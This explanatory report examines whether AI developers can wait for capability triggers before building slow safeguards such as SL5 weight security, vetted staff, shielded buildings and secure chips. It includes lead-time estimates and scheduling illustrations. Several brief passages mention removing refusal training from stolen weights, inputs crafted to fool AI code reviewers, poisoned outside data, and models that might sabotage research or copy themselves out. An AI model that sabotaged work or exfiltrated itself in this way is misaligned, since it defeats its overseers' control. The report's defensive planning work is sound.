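# AI safeguards that take years to build, and whether a developer can wait for a capability trigger

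## Capability triggers, safeguards and the timing problem

In AI safety, an if-then commitment is a developer's promise that if a future model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability, the developer will hold back training or release until certain safeguards are in place. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. By December 2025, twelve companies had published similar safety policies, nine of them with explicit capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

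A capability trigger lets a developer put off an expensive safeguard until there is evidence that it is needed. That works if the safeguard is quick to build, but some are not. Security strong enough to keep a determined state from copying a model may require new kinds of data centre, special hardware and vetted staff. The research organisation RAND warned in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that some of this work may take years. A developer that starts only when the capability appears could then have a dangerous model for a long time before it can protect it.

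### Model weights, and why theft defeats other restrictions

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A large model's weights fill terabytes of storage and together determine how it responds to any input. They are expensive to produce. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Anyone who copies the weights avoids that cost. A thief still needs computers to run the model, and RAND put the cost of running one in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because an engineer can memorize it, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights.

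Developers try to prevent misuse by training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering what users type and what the model answers, and monitoring accounts. The filters and account monitoring run on the developer's own servers, so they don't affect a thief who runs a private copy. Refusal training is built into the weights, but anyone who has the weights can remove it with further training. A 2024 primer on if-then commitments from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, cites experiments in which researchers did this cheaply to Meta's Llama 2. The NTIA, a US agency that advises on telecommunications policy, similarly observed that when a developer publishes a model's weights and people run it on their own machines, the developer loses much of its ability to monitor misuse. METR concludes that deployment safeguards work only while the developer keeps the weights secure.

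Theft of model weights is also permanent. A developer can withdraw a model while it patches a hole in its filter, but it cannot recall stolen copies of the weights. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

### The parts of an if-then commitment

The Carnegie primer works through one example in detail, a three-part commitment for a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction.

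The capability trigger is the "if". Company policies also call it a tripwire, threshold or critical capability level. Here it is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. In the primer's rough figures, the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise, and a "substantial chance" might mean more than 10 percent.

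The safeguards are the "then" part of the if-then commitment. The developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the advice, and may store the weights only where a terrorist is highly unlikely to obtain them.

Under the pause clause, a developer that cannot do this should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. According to the primer, in practice this probably means halting further development once there are warning signs that the trigger is close.

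Part of the appeal of capability triggers is that people who disagree about the future can sign the same commitment. Someone who expects the capability next year expects the safeguards next year too, while someone who thinks it will never come expects to pay for little beyond some testing. But this works only if the large costs fall after the trigger. If work on a safeguard has to begin years ahead, the sceptic must pay for something they think unnecessary, and the disagreement about timing returns. The primer acknowledges this difficulty and suggests that companies forecast when the capability will arrive and staff their security teams accordingly, which already means acting before the trigger is reached.

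Published policies differ most in their pause clauses. By METR's count, nine of the twelve companies set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Amazon pledges only to hold back deployment, while Microsoft pledges to pause both. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its post on version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026) explained that the company now separates the measures it will take whatever its competitors do from those it recommends to the whole industry. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause even where the policy does not require it, which is a much weaker commitment than a duty to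 pause.

### Five levels of weight security

Calling something secure means little without saying which attackers it should withstand. Most of this debate uses the scale from RAND's 2024 report, which defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should resist | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups when the target is a low priority |
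| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations that the strongest states care about most |

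The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 has also done everything in SL1 to SL3. RAND says a system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. The experts RAND interviewed, about thirty people, largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against anybody, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the strongest states.

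RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, the highest of its five security levels, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Later papers still use the scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to write requirements for the top level, takes its terms from RAND, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the five levels to the research ideas behind a model, which a person can reveal in a short conversation.

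The security level a developer needs depends on the trigger. The Carnegie example requires storage that terrorist organisations could not breach, which corresponds to about SL3. Google DeepMind, in the version of its framework that METR surveyed, recommends only SL2 for its own biological and chemical threshold. It recommends SL3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research and SL4 for one that can fully automate the work of a research team, but it adds that the whole field would have to adopt SL4 together.

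### When the safeguard takes longer than the warning

Whether a developer can wait for a capability trigger depends on lead time and warning time. Lead time runs from the decision to build a safeguard to the day it works. Warning time starts when the people in charge first accept a sign that a capability is coming, and ends when the capability arrives. Test results rarely settle the question at once, so some of the warning can be lost before those people agree that the sign is real. In its February post, Anthropic reported that some of its models had clearly approached a threshold, but that the company remained quite unsure whether they had passed it.

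Suppose the developer starts building at the first accepted sign. If warning time is at least as long as lead time, the safeguard is ready when the capability arrives, and waiting has cost nothing in safety. If it is shorter, there is an unready period, during which the capability exists and the safeguard does not. With $L$ for lead time and $W$ for warning time, its length is

$$U = \max(0,\ L - W).$$

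The Carnegie commitment, which has one trigger and two safeguards, can serve as an illustration. (The durations here are invented; the next section covers real ones.) Suppose the first sign of a model able to guide a novice to a weapon comes twelve months before the model itself. The filter that blocks such requests takes three months to build, so the developer can wait for the sign and still finish nine months early. The secure facility that would keep a state from getting the weights takes three years. If the developer starts building it when the sign appears, it opens two years after the model arrives. To have it ready in time, the developer would have had to start two years before anyone accepted the first sign.

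The two safeguards also differ in what happens if they are late. A filter guards against misuse by users, and a model has no outside users until the developer releases it, so a late filter delays the launch. The weights need protection as soon as training produces them, even if the developer never sells access, so if the facility is late, the developer may have to delay training. The policy of G42, an Emirati technology company, reflects this difference. G42 will restrict deployment if deployment safeguards fall short, and will pause further development of the model's capabilities if security falls short.

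During an unready period the developer has three options, and the record already offers something close to an example of each.

A developer can pause development. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the early training of its next model from November to January, partly to finish computing systems that better protect weights from theft. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put the delay at six weeks and quoted Amodei on "costly delays" in launching models. He called the delay a precaution and denied that any incident had prompted it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that he also called six weeks substantial in an industry whose American leaders are often only a few months apart. The facility in the illustration would require a pause about seventeen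 times as long.

The developer can keep training and running the model behind weaker security than it had promised. Some policies allow this in some circumstances. Google DeepMind's framework, as METR quotes it, allows the company to treat security below the recommended level as adequate, for instance if it matches what others apply to models of similar capability. The Carnegie primer describes "escape clauses", under which a developer may drop its commitments if a rival who ignores them is close to building something more capable. Opening a more secure facility later would not undo any theft that had already happened.

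A developer can also lower the requirement until its existing security is enough. In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the set of attackers its ASL-3 security standard had to cover. The earlier text excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised, as Anthropic (2026) records in the version history of its policy. Anthropic called the revision minor and did not tie it to a deadline in that notice, so the change does not establish that the company was running out of time. It does show that a developer can bring a standard closer to what it can meet by changing one footnote.

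None of the three is attractive when the gap is two years, and RAND's advice was to shorten it in advance. An organisation that must climb several levels within a few years should pick out the measures that will not fit into that span and begin them alongside the easier ones. That still leaves open what should set the work going. There are four main answers:

- The developer can wait for the trigger, start building then, and pause for as long as the safeguard is late.
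- It can set the trigger earlier, at a weaker capability than the dangerous one, so that the same event gives more warning.
- It can start on a forecast, committing money once projections put the capability within the safeguard's lead time, before any model shows a sign of it.
- It can prepare now and decide later, doing enough of the slow work in advance that the time left to switch the safeguard on is shorter than the warning it expects.

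## How long hardened security, vetted staff and secure buildings take

The three-year figure in the last example was invented. Few lead times have been published for the real safeguards, and those are rough. Nobody has yet built a site that meets SL5, so developers have to plan using expert judgement about whole groups of measures, or statements that a component takes "years".

Most of the figures come from three documents. RAND (2024) drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 from frontier AI companies, six national security officials and six people from the security industry. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that started in March 2025, wrote *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, version 0.1. The task force's technical track includes about a hundred people from AI companies, government and data-centre operators. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo proposed that the US government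 lead a national programme to make that level achievable.

| Component | Lead time given | Given by | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of eight urgent measures, such as gathering all copies of the weights in a few places | About a year, if the developer gives them priority | RAND | Expert estimate |
| Confidential computing | Harder than the other seven; no figure | RAND | Expert estimate |
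| Measures against the strongest states, such as fully isolated networks | Perhaps five years | RAND | Expert estimate, offered as an example |
| Buildings that follow the rules for classified rooms | Years of advance planning | *SL5 Standard for AI Security* | Assertion |
| Security features in AI chips | Years | *SL5 Standard for AI Security* | Assertion |
| Graded staff vetting | Years to build the organisation; no figure per person | *SL5 Standard for AI Security* | Assertion |
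| SL5 as a whole | Ready by 2028 or 2029, from a start in 2025 | *SL5 Standard for AI Security* | Target |
| SL5 as a whole, with a government programme | Two to three years | Nevo | Proposal |

No row in the table is based on a measurement. The totals look consistent, since five years from RAND's report ends in 2029, about when the Task Force hopes to be ready, but the sources are not independent. Sella Nevo was the first author of the RAND report, the Task Force took its definition of SL5 from RAND, and both groups thank some of the same experts, among them Jason Clinton of Anthropic and Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud. These are probably the right people to ask, but their agreement counts for less than three separate estimates would, and the Task Force's date is a target rather than an estimate.

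### One year or five

In 2024 RAND listed eight measures that it said frontier developers should treat as urgent and had not yet fully put in place. They include writing a security plan aimed at theft of the weights, moving all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems, and cutting the number of people who can reach them. RAND also recommended hardening the software through which people and programs use the model, running a programme against insider threats, and layering defences so that one failure does not expose the weights. Another measure is hiring an outside team to attack the developer's systems as a real adversary would. RAND thought most of the list was feasible within about a year.

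The eighth measure is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in a computer's memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the processor. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next strategic step, but in mid-2024 RAND judged it too immature for production use.

The urgent measures covered by the one-year estimate come mostly from RAND's descriptions of SL2 and SL3, except for confidential computing, which first appears at SL4. SL3 also requires measures outside the estimate, including a secured supply chain that extends to the air conditioners. A year is therefore roughly the time a motivated developer would need to get much of the way to SL3. In a talk titled *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, the Task Force's senior director, guessed that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. She warned that no lab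 had said so publicly. She gave the talk after RAND's report came out, but it is undated, so her guess can't be used to check whether a year was enough.

RAND wrote that the measures needed against the strongest attackers may take "significant time (e.g., five years)" to develop, implement and deploy, and it named three of them.

One security measure is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the place where a model's weights are stored. If the weights fill two terabytes, a thief could copy them in under half an hour over an ordinary ten-gigabit link, but would need about 185 days over a link that passes one megabit per second. The limit has to be in hardware, because an attacker who controls the software could remove a software limit.

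Another is a device that can run a model without releasing the model's weights. Banks and certificate authorities already protect cryptographic keys with a similar device, the hardware security module, which uses a key but never releases it. The last is a completely separate network for training and research.

RAND offered five years as an example and did not divide it among hardened security, vetted staff and secure buildings. It also left out of its SL5 description any measure that requires novel research or whose feasibility is unknown. The five years are therefore engineering time. A measure that depends on a scientific advance could take longer, and nobody can forecast how much longer.

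No one has published an estimate of how long SL4 alone would take to reach, although Google DeepMind's framework recommends that level for one of its thresholds. According to RAND, a developer at SL4 can no longer trust software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, and may have to change its data centre setup. Judging only from these measures, SL4 seems likely to take closer to five years than to one.

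The estimate also depends on which experts one believes about the threat. If those who thought SL3 would hold against any attacker are right, the slow measures are unnecessary and the lead time falls to a year or two. Few developers would want to base a plan on the most optimistic expert view.

### The parts a developer cannot add late

The Task Force based its standard on NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, and wrote additional requirements for 43 of those controls. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* covers only what a developer has to plan years ahead, mainly buildings, hardware and the organisation to run them, because nobody can add these at short notice. It leaves most of the controls in existing high-security rules to later versions, so a developer that met the requirements for all 43 controls would still not be at SL5.

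The selection is looser than that description suggests. The 43 controls include signing access agreements with staff and keeping a list of suppliers, and neither looks like a multi-year job on its own. The Task Force gives no duration for any single control, so a developer can learn from the standard what the slow work consists of, but not which part will finish last.

The buildings follow US rules for sensitive compartmented information facilities, the rooms where agencies handle their most closely guarded intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that muffles sound, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. Shielding keeps in the machines' radio emissions, because a skilled eavesdropper can reconstruct data from them, and a separate conditioned power supply stops anyone from inferring the machines' activity from the power line. Every entrance has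 a pair of interlocking doors. The cabinets that hold the most sensitive machines need their own shielding.

Most of this is hard to add to a finished data centre, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* asks builders to include as much of the shielding as they can during construction. But an architect would first need to know how much shielding the cabinets need and whether the weights require a separate rack, room or building, and the Task Force has not decided either. It lets a company's own security chief certify the site, and asks whether such a certificate means much compared with a government one.

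Government guidance for AI data centres is also unfinished. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from NIST, the US standards agency, covers threats and basic recommendations for the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to a separate initiative. Those areas account for most of the slow work. NIST took comments on the draft until late September 2026, so a company that breaks ground this year has to guess at some of the rules or build to existing ones written for much smaller rooms.

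Nevo's plan for an SL5 data centre starts with a feasibility study, then moves to small pilot sites and finally to full-scale construction costing tens of billions of dollars. The pilot sites would run models but not train them from scratch. In an emergency, they could also house a model that turns out, after training, to need protection. This would shorten the time that model goes without the security it needs, but the full facility would take just as long to build.

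Chip companies control the timetable for securing AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models. An accelerator normally sits in a server whose main processor can read the accelerator's memory, so an attacker who takes over the server can reach the weights. The Task Force wants accelerators to carry an identity key from the factory, deny the server access to their memory, encrypt what they send to other chips, run only signed code and resist physical tampering. Chip companies have to design in these features before tapeout, the point at which they send a finished design to the factory. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* states that the features take years to develop and that a customer cannot gain influence over a vendor's plans after the fact. A developer that asks too late has to wait for a later generation of chips.

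Current chips already provide some of the needed protection, but according to the Task Force, NVIDIA's Blackwell still relies on the server's processor to isolate memory and check code, and commercial designs do not try to withstand physical attack. A developer might be able to avoid waiting for new chips by doing software work that it controls: restricting the accelerator to a small set of fixed programs and verifying that none of them, alone or in combination, can leak the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists as an open question whether this approach can handle real training and research work.

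The isolated network looks quicker to buy. The standard calls for a network with no outside connection, containing "weight enclaves" that hold the models and only the software they need. Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. A company can buy such devices, but every machine that can reach protected information has to be inside one of the hardened buildings, so the network cannot start operating until those buildings open.

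Two uncertainties could lengthen the work. First, it may be impossible to secure a long-distance link against a state. Developers would then have to move large transfers between sites on encrypted drives, which might rule out training one model across several sites or force them to find new training methods first. The Task Force speculates that training could synchronise once a day by courier. Second, the bandwidth limit works only if the weights are much larger than everything else that has to leave the enclave. The Task Force acknowledges in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that developers would need other controls if that stopped being true, and it has not yet set a threshold.

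Vetting starts with sorting every job into one of five sensitivity levels. All staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for clearances, and people at the top two levels also sit interviews, as do their references. The company screens staff again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only top-level staff may enter the hardened areas without an escort, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires two authorised people to be present at all times. If that means around the clock, each area needs 336 hours of cleared staff time a week. Nine people working forty-hour weeks could just cover that, with no allowance for holidays or escorting repair technicians.

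Vetting time therefore depends as much on the number of people as on the time each person takes. Some of RAND's interviewees insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is cut to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut neither necessary nor feasible. Vetting thirty people is a modest project, but vetting a whole research staff and the vendors' engineers could take much longer.

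The Task Force does not know whether private vetting is enough. An employer can check only what the law lets a private party see, and California and Illinois restrict how closely it may monitor its staff. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* mentions classified contracts, information sharing with the government and new legislation as possible remedies. A developer can't schedule any of them by itself. Nevo expects that employment law may need to change and cites nuclear power, where US regulators already have special rules, as a precedent. In its 2026 report on algorithmic insights, RAND lists personnel programmes, buildings and supply-chain checks among the items to plan for early, and doubts that companies can do all of this without government help.

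### Why the longest chain sets the date

A developer can work on several of these components at once, so it should not add their lead times together. It should look for the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. If $d_j$ is the duration of step $j$, the earliest time at which that step can finish is

$$T_j = d_j + \max_{i} T_i,$$

where the maximum runs over the steps that $j$ has to wait for (and is zero if there are none). The lead time of the whole project is the finish time of its last step.

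The months in this example are again invented:

| Step | Months | Waits for | Earliest finish (month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Settle the requirements | 4 | nothing | 4 |
| 2. Design the building | 6 | step 1 | 10 |
| 3. Construct and shield it | 18 | step 2 | 28 |
| 4. Agree chip features with a vendor | 6 | step 1 | 10 |
| 5. Design and make the chips | 24 | step 4 | 34 |
| 6. Vet the staff | 9 | step 1 | 13 |
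| 7. Harden the software | 12 | step 1 | 16 |
| 8. Install and test everything | 4 | steps 3, 5, 6 and 7 | 38 |

The durations add up to 83 months, but some steps overlap, so the project takes 38 months, the length of its longest chain, which runs through the chips (steps 1, 4, 5 and 8). The building could start six months late, or vetting 21 months late, without delaying the project. Getting the chips ten months sooner would save only six months, because the building would then determine the finish date.

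Small changes in which tasks depend on others can affect the schedule as much as how long each task takes. The Task Force wants companies to screen outside engineers who have access to hardware development or critical components. If the vendor cannot start designing until its own people have passed the nine-month screening, chip work begins in month 13 instead of month 10, and the project takes 41 months. Vetting, which previously had almost two years of slack, is then on the critical path, so any delay in it would delay the project.

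Uncertainty also tends to push the date back. Suppose the building is equally likely to finish six months early or six months late, and the same holds independently for the chips. The chain through the building then takes 26 or 38 months, and the chain through the chips takes 32 or 44. The project has to wait for the slower chain, which averages 39.5 months over the four combinations, more than the 38 a planner gets from the central estimates. Finishing one chain early often saves no time because the other is still running.

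### Whether AI labour shortens the chain

AI labour is most likely to help with code. Leading AI developers can have codebases of up to billions of lines, and Nevo wants government programmes to audit such code automatically, rewrite the insecure parts and prove mathematically that critical pieces behave as intended. A shortage of expert time has limited this kind of work. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, the programmer who created the JavaScript runtime Bun, described an AI-assisted port of 535,496 lines of code that took 11 days. A port rewrites a program in a new form without changing what it does.

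That comes to nearly 49,000 lines a day. At that pace, a billion lines would take about 56 years, so an AI company could not rewrite all its code without running a great many ports in parallel. It may not need to rewrite it all, because the Task Force wants the enclaves to contain only the minimum of software, and the code that must withstand attacks by a state could be a small fraction of the total.

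A port is also easier to check than hardening, because someone can run the old and new programs and compare them. Hardening requires the developer to rule out behaviour that nobody has thought to test for. Sumner's account is one programmer's description of one project. It is evidence of how fast AI can produce code, but much weaker evidence of how fast anyone can come to trust that code against a hostile intelligence service.

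Using AI for the checking adds risks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* warns of malicious inputs designed to fool AI systems that review or harden code. It also treats a model that might sabotage research or copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, though its first version includes no measures aimed specifically at misaligned models. The standard requires testing and a cryptographic signature before any code may run next to the weights. If people have to approve each change, their reading speed limits the work, however quickly the model writes.

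Extra labour may not solve one software problem, which is detecting hidden instructions or poisoned examples in data from outside. According to the Task Force, detecting them reliably against sophisticated attackers is still an open research problem. Its interim answer is to hold all outside data in a separate staging area until it passes automated screening, with people reviewing what the screening flags. AI systems may well speed up the research, but nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come, so planners have no usable lead time for this part.

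The case that AI could speed up the work is weaker for the other components. AI could draft building plans, but concrete still has to cure and inspectors still have to visit. It could sort through a candidate's records, but it would not speed up interviews, references' replies or any change in the law. Chips are an intermediate case, since much of the work before tapeout is done on computers and might go faster with AI, but manufacturing and physical testing come afterwards.

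Speeding up the software work does not shorten the project if that work is not on the critical path. If AI cut the software hardening in this example from twelve months to one, the project would still take 38 months. If the first accepted sign of the capability came twelve months before the capability itself, the unready period would be 26 months with or without the improvement. To shorten the project, AI would have to speed up the chip work or make the workaround with fixed programs practical. With the workaround, software verification would replace chip design on the critical path, and AI labour could start to make a large difference.

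The same tools also help attackers. Nevo expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, who have to evaluate a new tool, get approval and coordinate before deploying it to critical systems. A site that a developer designs to resist the state attackers of 2026 may face stronger ones when it opens.

### What would pin the numbers down

The most useful thing would be a schedule that gives a time range for each step and its dependencies. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that helps run the Task Force, lists a concrete roadmap to SL5 among the group's main deliverables, alongside the standard. If the roadmap includes durations, outsiders could work out which sequence of steps determines the total time and dispute specific estimates.

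Records from comparable projects would also help, such as US government processing times for security clearances, construction schedules for past classified facilities, and chip makers' design cycles. Neither the Task Force nor Nevo ties a figure to any of them. Each would need adjusting. Government investigators can see records that private employers can't, so private vetting might finish sooner and find less. A typical classified room is much smaller than a building full of accelerators and needs far less power and cooling.

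A pilot would give a better estimate than any comparison. Building one small site of the kind Nevo proposes, and publishing the dates of its design, construction, staffing and first successful defence against a professional attack team, would show where delays occur. It would not show how long a training facility would take, because the pilots would only run models, not train them.

Chip vendors could narrow the range with little effort by stating which generation will isolate its own memory from the server, and when it will ship. Developers could help too, by publishing when they decided to start work they have since finished. Outsiders can tell from Anthropic's six-week delay roughly how late its new security systems ran, but they would also need the date the company decided to build them to know how long the work took.

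## The case for waiting for the trigger and pausing if unready

Nobody can yet give firm dates for when the slow safeguards will be ready or when the capabilities that make them necessary will arrive. One answer is for a developer to commit to the safeguards now, build them later, and pause if they aren't ready in time.

Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter have made the fullest case for promises of this kind. Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea in 2023. As a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, he then wrote the 2024 primer on if-then commitments and a sequel about which capabilities should count as triggers. Painter, then METR's policy director, defended the approach in a 2025 talk at a security conference. Both have a stake in the approach, since METR helps many companies write these policies and Karnofsky has ties to AI developers. In the sequel, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire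 Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025.

Their argument has four steps:

1. People disagree widely about when dangerous capabilities will arrive, and some think they never will.
2. The same people can agree on what a developer would need if a given capability did arrive.
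3. If the developer promises safeguards on that condition, it doesn't pay for costly protection against a danger that never comes.
4. If the capability arrives before the safeguards are ready, the developer pauses, so a late start costs time and money but not safety.

Neither man recommends leaving the slow work untouched until the trigger fires. They expect developers to plan ahead, with the pause as a backstop.

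### Agreeing without a shared date

Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, observed that debates about AI policy often become disputes between conflicting intuitions about how fast AI will improve. A conditional policy lets people avoid that argument, and if the sceptics are wrong, the developer has already worked out how to respond. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the post that launched the idea, made the same case both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay by another supporter, called the approach "evaluation-gated scaling" and presented it as more concrete than what advocates of a general pause were asking for.

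Painter counted up to 20 companies that committed at the AI summit in Seoul to write such a policy. They included Meta, Mistral and xAI, which the Carnegie Endowment primer lists among the best-known companies focused on models with public weights. Signing is easy for a company that doesn't expect to reach the trigger, so the commitments are good evidence that people who disagree about when it will be reached can make the same promise, but weak evidence that they will all keep it.

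Choosing the triggers still requires some forecasting. One of Karnofsky's five tests for a good trigger is that the capability might emerge relatively soon. He keeps this forecast rough by sticking mostly to things that some humans can already do and that an AI could do through a computer, as a remote worker would. Another test is the size of the harm, and he looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion.

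Even people who set aside when a capability will arrive can disagree about how much harm it would do. According to Painter, many companies ask whether the tests measure any danger beyond what someone could already do with a search engine. Karnofsky thinks the case for very high damage is probably weaker for cyberattacks than for some of his other triggers. But researchers can study harm before the capability exists, while no comparable experiment would reveal when it will arrive. Karnofsky suggests having a human expert, as a stand-in for a future model, advise novices on a safe laboratory task and measuring how much further they get.

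### What a late start saves

Karnofsky reserves if-then commitments for safeguards that are very costly or, "more importantly, take a lot of advance preparation". His examples are filters and training that reliably stop users from getting dangerous help, strong security for model weights, and assurance that a model will not seek power against its developers' wishes. If quick, cheap measures would bring a risk down to a low level, he thinks a developer should take them as soon as the risk seems even somewhat plausible.

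This complicates the claim that waiting saves money. The saving comes from not starting until the trigger, but the safeguards that meet his test will be late if nobody starts until then. Waiting still saves money on average if the resulting pause is cheap enough or the capability is unlikely enough.

Suppose a safeguard costs $C$, the capability has a probability $p$ of ever arriving, and starting at the trigger would force a pause that costs $D$. Building early costs $C$ whatever happens. Waiting costs $C + D$, but only if the capability arrives, so the average cost is $p(C + D)$. Waiting is cheaper when

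$$D < \frac{C(1-p)}{p}.$$

Suppose a secure facility costs $1 billion (again an invented figure) and the pause lasts two years, as in the earlier illustration. If the capability has a 50 percent chance of arriving, waiting is cheaper only if the pause costs less than $1 billion, or about $42 million a month. If the chance is 10 percent, the limit rises to $9 billion, or $375 million a month.

Someone who doubts the capability will arrive can have a sound financial reason to wait, while a colleague who expects it has an equally sound reason to start.

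The calculation also favors waiting by assuming that the developer really does pause and that nobody steals anything in the meantime. It should include what customers lose when a pause delays useful products, since Karnofsky counts delayed benefits among the downsides of a safeguard.

### The forecast needed to comply

An if-then commitment removes, or nearly removes, the need for people to agree on when a capability will arrive before they sign anything. To comply, the developer still needs its own estimate of the date so that it can start slow safeguard work in time.

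Strictly, a developer can keep its promise without any forecast, by pausing for the whole unready period. It needs one if it wants to keep the promise without a long pause. Let $H$ be the head start, meaning the time between starting work and the first accepted sign of the capability. With lead time $L$ and warning time $W$ as before, the unready period becomes

$$U = \max(0,\ L - W - H).$$

For the three-year facility with twelve months of warning, a developer that waits for the sign ($H = 0$) is unready for two years. A head start of 12 months halves that period, and one of 24 months removes it.

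Karnofsky expected companies to have such a forecast, and the staffing plan in the Carnegie Endowment primer depends on one, because it has the capability arriving "in N years". OpenAI went further in the first version of its policy, in December 2023, by making the forecast part of the trigger. It promised to harden its security if it reached, or forecast that it would reach, its "high" risk level, and to have that security in place by the time a model got there.

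A commitment meant to avoid arguments about timing now depends on an estimate of timing, which might look like a retreat. A defender can reply that a private forecast is much easier to work with, because it has to persuade only the executives who set the budget, not sceptics, regulators or rival companies. The executives can also revise it easily. If models improve more slowly than expected, the company moves the expected date later and hires more slowly.

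The forecast may not need to be very detailed either. The Carnegie Endowment primer says that many different threats call for the same safeguards, especially strong weight security, and that these would probably also help against threats nobody has thought of. A developer planning a secure facility therefore needs to estimate when the first capability that requires it will arrive, but can be wrong about which capability that will be.

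The reply is strongest for the early steps. In the invented schedule for the three-year project, the developer spends the first ten months settling requirements, designing the building and agreeing chip features with a vendor. If it stopped then, it would have spent mostly staff time. After that it pays for construction and a chip design, and it can't recover that money by revising its forecast. The developer can easily revise a private forecast, but the steps it takes based on that forecast become steadily more expensive to reverse, and it has to commit to the expensive ones well before the trigger could confirm that the forecast was right.

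### Whether the promise moves money early

Defenders also claim that these policies get companies to spend on security before any trigger is reached. Painter said he had seen this happen. According to him, executives tend to see model development as essential to the company, and security as nice to have but unrelated to the product. Once they have written down which protections each capability will require, they realise that security could become the "rate-limiting step" on building better models, and they hire people to work on it.

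Painter gave no figures, and he could not observe what the same companies would have done without a policy. But Anthropic gave a similar account. The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes it as saying that its security team, among others, had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting its stricter ASL-3 standard in time. Anthropic later wrote that the policy had pushed it to develop stronger safeguards, though its main example was the filters that block dangerous content.

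Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives a more detailed and less flattering account from inside the company. The ASL-3 target led Anthropic to build up its security capacity faster and to work on limiting how quickly data can leave its systems. But he considers the result a mix of success and failure, because he worries that the focus on model weights drew effort away from duller improvements that would help against many kinds of attack.

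The urgency disappeared for the levels above ASL-3. Staff generally understood those levels to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky describes the goals as "daunting and abstract". The company could gamble on ambitious projects that would probably waste resources, or it could improve security bit by bit and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. He concluded that a public goal drives work when it is ambitious but achievable, and that these were not close to achievable.

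Part of the trouble may have been that nobody had specified what to build. Anthropic had deliberately left the later levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in as the capabilities became clearer. That is sensible for a safeguard that takes three months, but the requirements for a shielded building must be settled before any other work on it can start. Leaving them open until the capability is near uses up the time that a private forecast was supposed to gain.

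This is one person's account of one company, and different management might have responded differently. Still, it weakens the defenders' case where that case most needs support. In 2024 Karnofsky argued that if-then commitments were designed for safeguards that need long preparation, but at Anthropic the commitment seems to have worked best on safeguards the company could finish fairly soon.

Some later proposals explicitly call for early preparation. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues still favour a conditional response, in which companies would move resources away from the riskiest research if automated AI research crossed a threshold. But they warn that this will be impossible "without preparation now".

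### A pause as long as the lead time

If the private forecast is wrong, or the company does not act on it, the pause has to limit the remaining risk. How well it does so depends on which activities the developer must stop. METR proposed in 2023 that a developer unable to protect a dangerous model's weights should secure them as well as it can and build no further models with such capabilities. The Carnegie Endowment primer is stricter and says the developer should not even store the model.

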